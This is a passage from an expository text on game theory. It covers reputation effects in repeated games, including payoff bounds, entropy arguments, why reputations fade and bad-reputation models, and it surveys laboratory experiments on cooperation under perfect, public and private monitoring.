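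If μ is 0.01, six such surprises raise this probability to at least 0.64. Buyers must then expect high effort and order the customised product. An ordinary seller can always imitate the commitment type. At worst, it then earns 0 in the first six periods and 2 in every later one, a discounted average of 2δ⁶, so no Nash equilibrium gives it less than this. This lower bound is above 1 if δ exceeds 0.891, and reaches 1.5 when δ is 0.953.

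### The entropy argument

Noise makes surprises harder to count, because high effort sometimes produces a bad signal that lowers the buyers' opinion of the seller. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) found lower and upper bounds on the long-lived player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. If the signals distinguish that player's strategies, then for almost all payoffs both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. The Stackelberg payoff is the most the player could get by publicly committing to a strategy.

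Gossner gave a simpler proof in 2011, which Mailath and Samuelson set out. It measures how badly buyers predict the signals when the seller always makes a high effort. Let h(y) be the true probability of signal y under high effort and f(y) the probability that buyers assign to it. Their prediction error, also called relative entropy, is

Σ h(y) × ln[h(y)/f(y)],

where the sum runs over all signals. The error is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

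Now take a whole sequence of signals. Buyers think the seller is the commitment type with probability μ, so they must give the sequence at least μ times its true probability under constant high effort. The true probability divided by the forecast is therefore at most 1/μ, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/μ). Probabilities of successive signals multiply, so the logarithm for the sequence is the sum of the logarithms for each period. Averaging over the sequences that high effort produces gives

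total expected prediction error ≤ ln(1/μ).

This holds for any number of periods, and whatever buyers believe about how an ordinary seller behaves. At μ = 0.01, the total is at most 4.605. In the discounted average, no period has a weight above 1 − δ, so that average is at most (1 − δ)ln(1/μ). It is sure to be no more than a chosen level d if

δ ≥ 1 − d/ln(1/μ).

With a prior of μ = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this threshold is 0.989. Reducing μ to 0.0001 raises it only to 0.995, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of μ.

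The last step uses prediction errors to bound the seller's payoff. If buyers see past efforts, any buyer who orders the standard product has a prediction error of at least ln 2, or 0.693. If the average error is 0.05, buyers therefore order the standard product in at most 7.2% of periods, weighted by discounting, and the seller's payoff is at least 1.86.

If signals are wrong with probability ε, a buyer who thinks high and low effort equally likely expects good and bad signals equally often. That forecast is closer to the truth, and its error is only

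D = ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε)ln(1 − ε).

The seller's payoff floor is then

2 × [1 − (1 − δ)ln(1/μ)/D].

At an error rate of 1/3, D is 0.057, so a d of 0.05 is far too large. It guarantees the seller only 0.23, but the seller could get at least 1 by always making a low effort.

### What the threshold guarantees

The next table compares this guarantee for μ = 0.01 with what tolerant grim trigger can achieve when buyers know the seller is ordinary.

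| Error rate ε | D | δ that guarantees a payoff of 1.5 | Known ordinary seller: minimum δ for tolerant grim trigger | Known ordinary seller: best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.962 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.980 | 0.588 | 1.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.990 | 0.714 | 1.667 |
| 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.997 | none | 1 |

Above the tolerant grim trigger threshold, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the players may end up in a worse one. Above the reputation threshold, every Nash equilibrium gives the ordinary seller at least 1.5. The reputation threshold is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. With perfect monitoring, the count of six surprises gives the same guarantee from δ = 0.953, a little below the 0.962 in the table.

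Reputation can also raise a seller's payoff when threats alone cannot sustain cooperation. At an error rate of 1/3, a seller known to be ordinary would lose 1 per period to false alarms, which is the entire gain from cooperation. Mailath and Samuelson report that low effort in every period is then the only sequential equilibrium outcome at any δ. If there is instead a 1% chance that the seller is the commitment type, a sufficiently patient seller is guaranteed more than the payoff from low effort in every period.

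The floor applies to the seller's payoff and does not guarantee buyers high effort. The seller could earn even more, almost 2.5, by making a high effort only slightly more than half the time, if buyers expected exactly that. But such a reputation takes longer to build. Suppose buyers see past efforts and assign probability 0.01 to each of two types, one that always makes a high effort and one that does so two thirds of the time. Imitating the second type then gives a higher floor than imitating the first only when δ is above 0.998.

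The proof doesn't require the seller to know what buyers have seen, so it also covers private monitoring if later buyers learn earlier buyers' signals and those signals depend only on the seller's actions.

### Why reputations fade

Under imperfect monitoring, an ordinary seller can't permanently keep a reputation for being the commitment type. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that buyers eventually become almost certain that the seller is ordinary. The result requires that every signal is possible, that each side's behaviour can be inferred from enough signals, and that the seller would gain by departing from the commitment type's action once buyers expected that action.

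The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the reputation lasts. Buyers keep receiving informative signals, so they can remain unsure of the seller's type only if they expect both types to behave almost identically. They then order the customised product regardless of the latest signals. The seller eventually realises this and exerts low effort, because a bad signal no longer has consequences. Buyers can work this out, which contradicts their belief that both types behave alike.

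The seller can calculate the buyers' beliefs when signals are public, but when they are private, the seller has to infer from noisy evidence of the buyers' orders that the buyers have stopped reacting. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2007 that reputations fade with private signals too.

This is compatible with the payoff floor, which concerns the seller's expected payoff at the start. At δ = 0.997, payoffs after the first thousand periods have a total weight of only 5%, so a reputation that disappears later can still be very valuable at the start. The floor also falls as the reputation does. In the last row of the table, if buyers' belief in the commitment type drops from 1% to 0.01%, the floor drops from 1.5 to about 1, a payoff the seller could get without any reputation. In that example, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria for very patient sellers that are worth more than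 1.75 at the start but almost certainly end in permanent low effort.

One argument is that the distant future still matters to a social planner who cares about later buyers, and to an analyst who doesn't know how long a relationship has lasted.

A reputation can last under perfect monitoring because buyers learn nothing about the seller's type if both types exert high effort in every period. But outside information about the seller's type can weaken the reputation. Suppose buyers also receive a tip each period about whether the seller is ordinary. A bound that Mailath and Samuelson take from work by Hu guarantees a very patient seller a payoff of at least 1.77 if tips are right 60% of the time, but only 1.02 if they are right 70% of the time. The bound doesn't collapse at once because unexpected high effort still sharply raises the probability buyers assign to the commitment type, even after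 many tips that the seller is ordinary.

### Keeping buyers uncertain

*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) groups later models of lasting reputations by what sustains the reputation: competition between long-lived players, types that change over time, or buyers with limited memories. In its own model, long-lived players can lose their positions, with a probability that depends on what happens in the game. Their effective discount factors therefore change over time and may stay well below 1, where results for very patient players need not apply.

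A competent firm can have a lasting reason to work hard if its type might change. Suppose buyers don't know whether the firm is competent or inept, and an inept firm can only exert low effort. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation in Markets* (2024) explains why effort stops if types never change. After a long run of good signals, buyers are almost certain that the firm is competent, so one bad signal hardly affects their opinion and the firm can safely reduce its effort. If an inept owner might have taken over unnoticed, buyers never become that certain, so the firm has to keep proving that it is competent.

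Short memories also prevent buyers from learning too much. In a simple version of a model by Liu, which Mailath and Samuelson present, each buyer sees only the seller's last action and initially believes the seller is at least 50% likely to be the commitment type. After high effort, buyers order the customised product and an ordinary seller exploits them by choosing low effort. After low effort, the ordinary seller chooses high effort half the time, until a high effort restores the reputation. This cycle is an equilibrium for any δ above 1/2. It gives the seller a payoff of 2 when the last effort was high, and 3 − 1/δ when it was low.

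Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, assumes that buyers see how often the seller took each action in the last K periods, but not the order. If higher effort makes buyers more willing to trust, as in the seller game above, and the payoffs meet some further conditions, a patient seller can secure nearly the full commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even when K is 1. Buyers are guaranteed nearly their highest feasible payoff only if K is below a cutoff, because a longer memory weakens their incentive to punish the seller.

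The guarantee can disappear if buyers also see what other buyers chose. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, lets each buyer see the seller's last K actions and at least the previous buyer's choice. A trusted seller earns 1 from high effort and 1 + g from low effort, while a distrusted one earns −l and 0. If the commitment type is sufficiently unlikely, there are equilibria in which the seller's payoff is 0 whenever δ is above

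max{g/(1 + g), l/(1 + l)}.

This is the minimum discount factor of the two-state strategy under perfect monitoring, but here it marks where reputation can fail.

In such an equilibrium, the first buyer distrusts the seller and later buyers nearly always copy the one before. A buyer who sees high effort met with distrust fears that the seller is rebuilding a reputation only to exploit it. Persistent high effort eventually earns buyers' trust, but this takes longer when the seller is more patient, which cancels the benefit of patience.

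Private information can restore the guarantee. Suppose each buyer sees all earlier buyers' choices and gets a private signal of the seller's current effort. Pei proves that a patient seller can then secure the full commitment payoff in every equilibrium if and only if some signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence of high effort. Buyers who receive such a signal trust the seller whatever earlier buyers did, so they don't simply copy them.

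### When concern for reputation destroys trade

The payoff floor also fails when buyers can avoid the seller. If buyers see effort only after buying, those who expect low effort stay away and never get evidence that they were wrong. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which the seller earns 0 in equilibrium even though buyers think the commitment type is possible.

Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show that concern for reputation can destroy trade. Their long-lived player is a car mechanic. Half of all cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. An ordinary mechanic wants to do the right repair. Suppose the right repair gives the mechanic and the customer a payoff of 1 each, and the wrong one gives them −2 each. Customers see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which were needed. They think there is a small chance that the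 mechanic is a bad type who replaces every engine.

With a 1% prior, eight engine replacements in a row would make customers think a bad type more than two thirds likely, even if they expected an ordinary mechanic to be honest. They would then stay away for good. After seven replacements, suppose the next car really needs an engine. An honest repair is worth 1 − δ, because it is the mechanic's last. A needless tune-up proves that the mechanic is not the bad type. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be ordinary, it is worth

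−2(1 − δ) + δ.

The mechanic therefore prefers the needless tune-up if δ is above 3/4. Customers foresee this and stop hiring after seven replacements. The seventh replacement then ends the business, so the mechanic avoids it for the same reason, and the argument repeats back to the first car. If δ is above 3/4, nobody hires the mechanic, however small the chance of a bad type.

A less patient mechanic is honest even when replacing one more engine would end the business. In that equilibrium, the mechanic loses customers only if the first eight cars all need new engines, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Honest trade in this example therefore requires a discount factor no higher than some maximum.

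*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) finds that two features cause the result in a wider class of games: customers can choose not to participate, and anything the long-lived player does to attract them might look like the work of a bad type. Letting customers see whether repairs succeeded doesn't help unless this information is perfectly accurate. Adding a type committed to honest repairs helps only if that type is likely enough. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss is avoidable when customers also have long-run objectives.

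### Facing a patient opponent

Short-lived buyers respond only to what they expect the seller to do today. A long-lived opponent must also consider how its response today will affect the future, and may fear punishments that never occur.

One of Mailath and Samuelson's examples can be read as a supplier serving a regular customer. Good service and a full order give each of them 10. With a reduced order, the customer gets 9 and the supplier loses almost 8. The customer alternates between full and reduced orders because there is a 10% chance that the supplier is an enforcer, who would punish any departure from this pattern forever. Alternating is worth about 9.5 to a patient customer. Always placing full orders would be worth at most 9.1, since the customer would get 10 from an ordinary supplier but no more than 1 from an enforcer. The customer therefore never departs from the pattern to find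 out which type the supplier is. Even a very patient supplier who always gives good service earns an average of only slightly more than 1.

*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) shows that noise can solve this problem. If the more patient player sees only imperfect signals of the opponent's actions, mistakes occasionally trigger every reward and punishment. The opponent can then learn how the patient player responds to each situation.

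One example is a prisoner's dilemma where g = l = 1 and each action comes out wrong with probability ε. Any pure strategy with finite memory might be a commitment type. If both players are patient, the more patient one gets close to 3/2 − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium. At ε = 0.1 this is 1.3, compared with 0.9 each from mutual cooperation. That player could reach 1.3 by alternating between cooperation and defection while the opponent always cooperates, so a strong reputation can produce very unequal cooperation.

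The result holds for any positive amount of noise, but less noise requires a higher discount factor for the more patient player, because the opponent has fewer chances to learn about the punishments when mistakes are rare. If a punishment follows only a particular mistake, the opponent sees it about once in ten periods when that mistake has a 10% chance, but about once in a thousand when the chance is 0.1%.

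The guarantee depends on one player being much more patient than the other. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) obtains similar limits for equally patient players who see each other's actions. It considers only strategies that remain optimal whatever the players believe about each other's type. Such equilibria don't exist in every game. Where they do, the informed player is sure of the Stackelberg payoff if the action that earns it also holds the opponent to the lowest payoff the opponent can be forced to accept. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but the action is defection, which guarantees a payoff of 0.

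## What laboratory experiments show

The thresholds determine when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but they don't predict whether people will cooperate. To test this, experimenters pay subjects to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the continuation probability as δ. In all the treatments compared below, δ was well above the minimum for at least one cooperative strategy, yet average cooperation ranged from 24% to 85%.

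### Perfect, public and private signals

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compares three treatments that differed only in what subjects could see. The 206 subjects played a series of games, each with a new partner. The payoffs were equivalent to g = l = 0.357, so the benefit of cooperation was 3.8 times its cost, and δ was 0.9. Under perfect monitoring, subjects saw their partner's actions. In the other two treatments, each action produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, but under private monitoring each saw only the signal about their partner. Payoffs had the same random component in every treatment, so differences in financial risk can't explain the results.

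The table includes a prediction from a belief-free strategy that reacts only to the latest signal. As with Takahashi's records, a good signal must raise the chance of cooperating by c/[δb(1 − 2ε)] compared with a bad one, so the minimum discount factor is the same as for the two-state strategy. Cooperation rates come from the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
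| Minimum δ, two-state strategy | 0.263 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Response to a good signal, predicted | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Response to a good signal, observed | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Estimated share who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |

Subjects still cooperated under private monitoring, and their cooperation rate over all rounds was not significantly different from the rate in either of the other treatments. Partners with private signals chose the same action 66% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than if they had chosen independently with the same cooperation rates.

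Subjects did not do this by playing the belief-free equilibrium, however. That equilibrium predicts the weakest response to signals under perfect monitoring, but subjects responded most strongly there. The two-state strategy fits no better. With these parameters, a cooperating player using it would defect after about 5% of bad signals, whereas subjects with private signals defected after 53%. The 53% is an average across people who follow different strategies, but the gap is very large.

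Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which mixture of strategies from a fixed list best explained subjects' choices. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger were common under perfect monitoring. Under private monitoring, the most common cooperative strategy, used by an estimated 20% of subjects, was to keep a running score between −2 and 2, adding a point for each good signal, subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperating unless the score was negative. Another 10% cooperated until they saw three bad signals in a row, then defected permanently. Under both strategies, players usually keep cooperating after a single bad signal that follows several good ones, which makes sense if that signal is probably an error.

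In this experiment, subjects cooperated more with noisy public signals than with perfect monitoring, but noise does not always have this effect. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, found that subjects earned less as a public signal became noisier, though even with high noise they earned more than the theoretical maximum. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noise in payoffs reduces cooperation when players have to infer their partner's actions from what they earn. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) have since run an experiment with public signals whose correlation depends on both players' actions, as in Awaya and Krishna's model.

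### How strongly people retaliate

If signals are less accurate, a belief-free strategy has to respond to them more strongly. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested this with 224 students in Tokyo. Half received private signals that were right 90% of the time, and half received signals that were right 70% of the time. The payoffs were equivalent to g = l = 2/9, which makes the benefit of cooperation 5.5 times its cost, and δ was 29/30, or 0.967.

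| | 90% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum δ, belief-free strategy | 0.227 | 0.455 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation observed | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Retaliation required for indifference | 0.235 | 0.470 |

Retaliation here is the difference between the cooperation rates after good and bad signals. Subjects retaliated more than the equilibrium requires when signals were accurate, and much less than it requires when signals were poor. If a partner retaliated at these average rates and reacted only to the latest signal, each unit a player gave up to cooperate would return 1.55 units at 90% accuracy but only 0.61 at 70%. At 70%, a purely selfish player would do better by always defecting. Averaging over subjects instead of choices gives lower rates of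 retaliation, 0.297 and 0.247, but the same conclusion.

Kayaba and colleagues estimate that more than half of the subjects in each treatment used strategies that respond to the latest signal with some probability. Only 13% of subjects in the high-accuracy treatment and 5% in the low-accuracy treatment responded with roughly the strength that a belief-free equilibrium requires. People may therefore use strategies that look like the belief-free ones without balancing their partner's incentives.

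The two studies reach different conclusions about how people forgive. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that subjects often wait for several bad signals before punishing, but they considered only strategies that prescribe a definite action. Kayaba and colleagues added strategies that randomise, and these accounted for many of the subjects who did not always punish. Even so, Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 38% of subjects at high accuracy and 21% at low accuracy used strategies with longer memories. Under review strategies, we would expect longer memories to be more common at low accuracy, since counting signals is most useful when each one is unreliable.

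### Strangers

Camera and Casari varied what their groups of strangers could see or do. The table gives the minimum δ for contagion, or for a version in which everyone who can see a defection responds to it. The actual δ was always 0.95.

| Group and information | Minimum δ | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Four players who see only their own meetings | 0.443 | 59.5% |
| The same, with an option to pay for punishment | 0.443 | 74.2% |
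| Four players who see everyone's actions without names | 0.25 | 58.6% |
| Four players who see everyone's actions with names | 0.25 | 81.5% |
| Fourteen players who see only their own meetings | 0.65 | 23.6% |

Showing subjects everyone's actions without names almost halves the minimum discount factor, but it did not increase cooperation. Adding names raised cooperation by 23 percentage points, although it left the minimum discount factor unchanged. Names let subjects punish only the people who cheated them and keep cooperating with everyone else. This requires a δ of at least 0.5, which is higher than contagion requires. Camera and Casari find that subjects tended to punish this way and to disregard what a partner had done to others.

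In the punishment treatment, a subject could pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner. Cooperators punished 58% of the partners who cheated them, although a selfish player would never do this, so the threat should have had no effect. After punishing, they cooperated in the next period 76% of the time, compared with 47% when they had not punished. Punishing the cheater seems to have partly replaced defecting against later partners, which would have spread defection further.

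With 14 players, the δ of 0.95 was still well above the minimum for contagion to deter the first defection. At that δ, a player who had just been cheated would rather slow the contagion than spread it, but Ellison's amnesties could solve this because all subjects saw the random number that decided whether the game continued. Inexperience explains only part of the low cooperation. The groups of 14 played one game each and the groups of four played five, but the groups of four already cooperated 55% of the time in their first two games. Camera and Casari cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs with groups of 6 to 14 and a δ of 0.9, in which subjects cooperated only 6% of the time. The payoffs were equivalent to g = l = 1, for which contagion needs a δ of at least 0.82 in a group of 14, so cooperation was possible in principle there too.

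Records of a partner's past made little difference to cooperation in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues. Their 192 subjects also played in groups of four, with a δ of 14/15 (0.933). Without records, contagion again needs a δ of at least 0.443, and subjects cooperated 52.1% of the time. The rate was 50.7% when subjects saw their partner's last five actions, and 58.5% when they also saw what that partner's opponents had done. None of these differences is statistically significant.

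Treatments that show subjects only five of their partner's actions are a weak test of Takahashi's strict equilibrium, which needs records of at least 14 periods at this δ. Treatments with fuller records are a better test, because belief-free cooperation then requires a δ of only 0.4 and information about the last period.

An estimated 36% of subjects based their choices on the partner's past when they saw only actions, and 58% did so when they saw the fuller records. But more than 15% of subjects in every treatment always defected. Kamei and colleagues attribute the weak effect of records largely to these players and connect it to Sugaya and Wolitzky's result about bad types. That theorem concerns large populations, but small groups are also vulnerable. If 15% of people always defect, only 52% of groups of four contain no such player.

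### The risk of cooperating alone

Always defecting is also an equilibrium in all of these games, so even a subject who understands that cooperation could be an equilibrium has to guess whether the partner will try it. The minimum discount factor for grim trigger, g/(1 + g), does not depend on l, the loss a player suffers by cooperating when the partner defects.

The risk-dominance threshold, associated with Blonski and Spagnolo, includes this loss. Suppose that monitoring is perfect and a player thinks a new partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. These are the two strategies in Bhaskar and Obara's mixture, and with the same payoffs, grim trigger is at least as good on average when

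1 − (1 − δ)l ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g),

which gives

δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

In the running example, requiring risk dominance raises the minimum discount factor from 1/3 to 1/2. If l, the loss from being cheated, were 2 instead of 1/2, the minimum for a cooperative equilibrium would still be 1/3, but the risk-dominance threshold would be 0.714. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* notes that cooperation rates in experiments do depend on the payoff from being cheated.

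The same formula gave the upper limit on δ for Bhaskar and Obara's mixture when errors are vanishingly rary, because their players must be willing to defect when they think the partner has a 50% chance of cooperating. For cooperation to be risk dominant, players must instead be willing to cooperate at that belief. Without restarts or threads, their mixture therefore works only where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant.

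In their survey of experiments with perfect monitoring, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but this alone does not make most people cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt that the partner will cooperate. One of their own experiments used payoffs equivalent to g = 2.57 and l = 1.86, for which the equilibrium threshold is 0.72 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.816. Cooperation rates at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 diverged as subjects gained experience.

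Passing the risk-dominance threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the perfect-monitoring treatment of Aoyagi and colleagues, the threshold was 0.417 and δ was 0.9. Grim trigger was therefore a better choice than always defecting for anyone who thought at least 4% of partners were using it. An estimated 31% of subjects always defected anyway, so a reasonable fear of being cheated can't fully explain their choice.

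The risk grows quickly with the size of a group that relies on contagion. If each player has a 15% chance of being someone who always defects, the chance that a player faces no such person is 61% in a group of four but only 12% in a group of 14. This may help to explain why the larger groups cooperated so little, even though their δ was well above the minimum needed for a cooperative equilibrium.

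Noise makes the risk of cooperating harder to measure, because the risk depends on which cooperative strategy a player considers. The two-state strategy never passes the risk-dominance test, because any doubt about the partner favours defection, whatever δ is. Defectors can invade it for the same reason. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which chance sometimes changed the action a subject had chosen. Risk dominance based on tit-for-tat had not explained cooperation there, but it did when they used Payback, a similar strategy that can be sustained in equilibrium.

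Players who can talk before choosing their strategies may be less uncertain about each other. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a critical discount factor for this case that differs from both the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.
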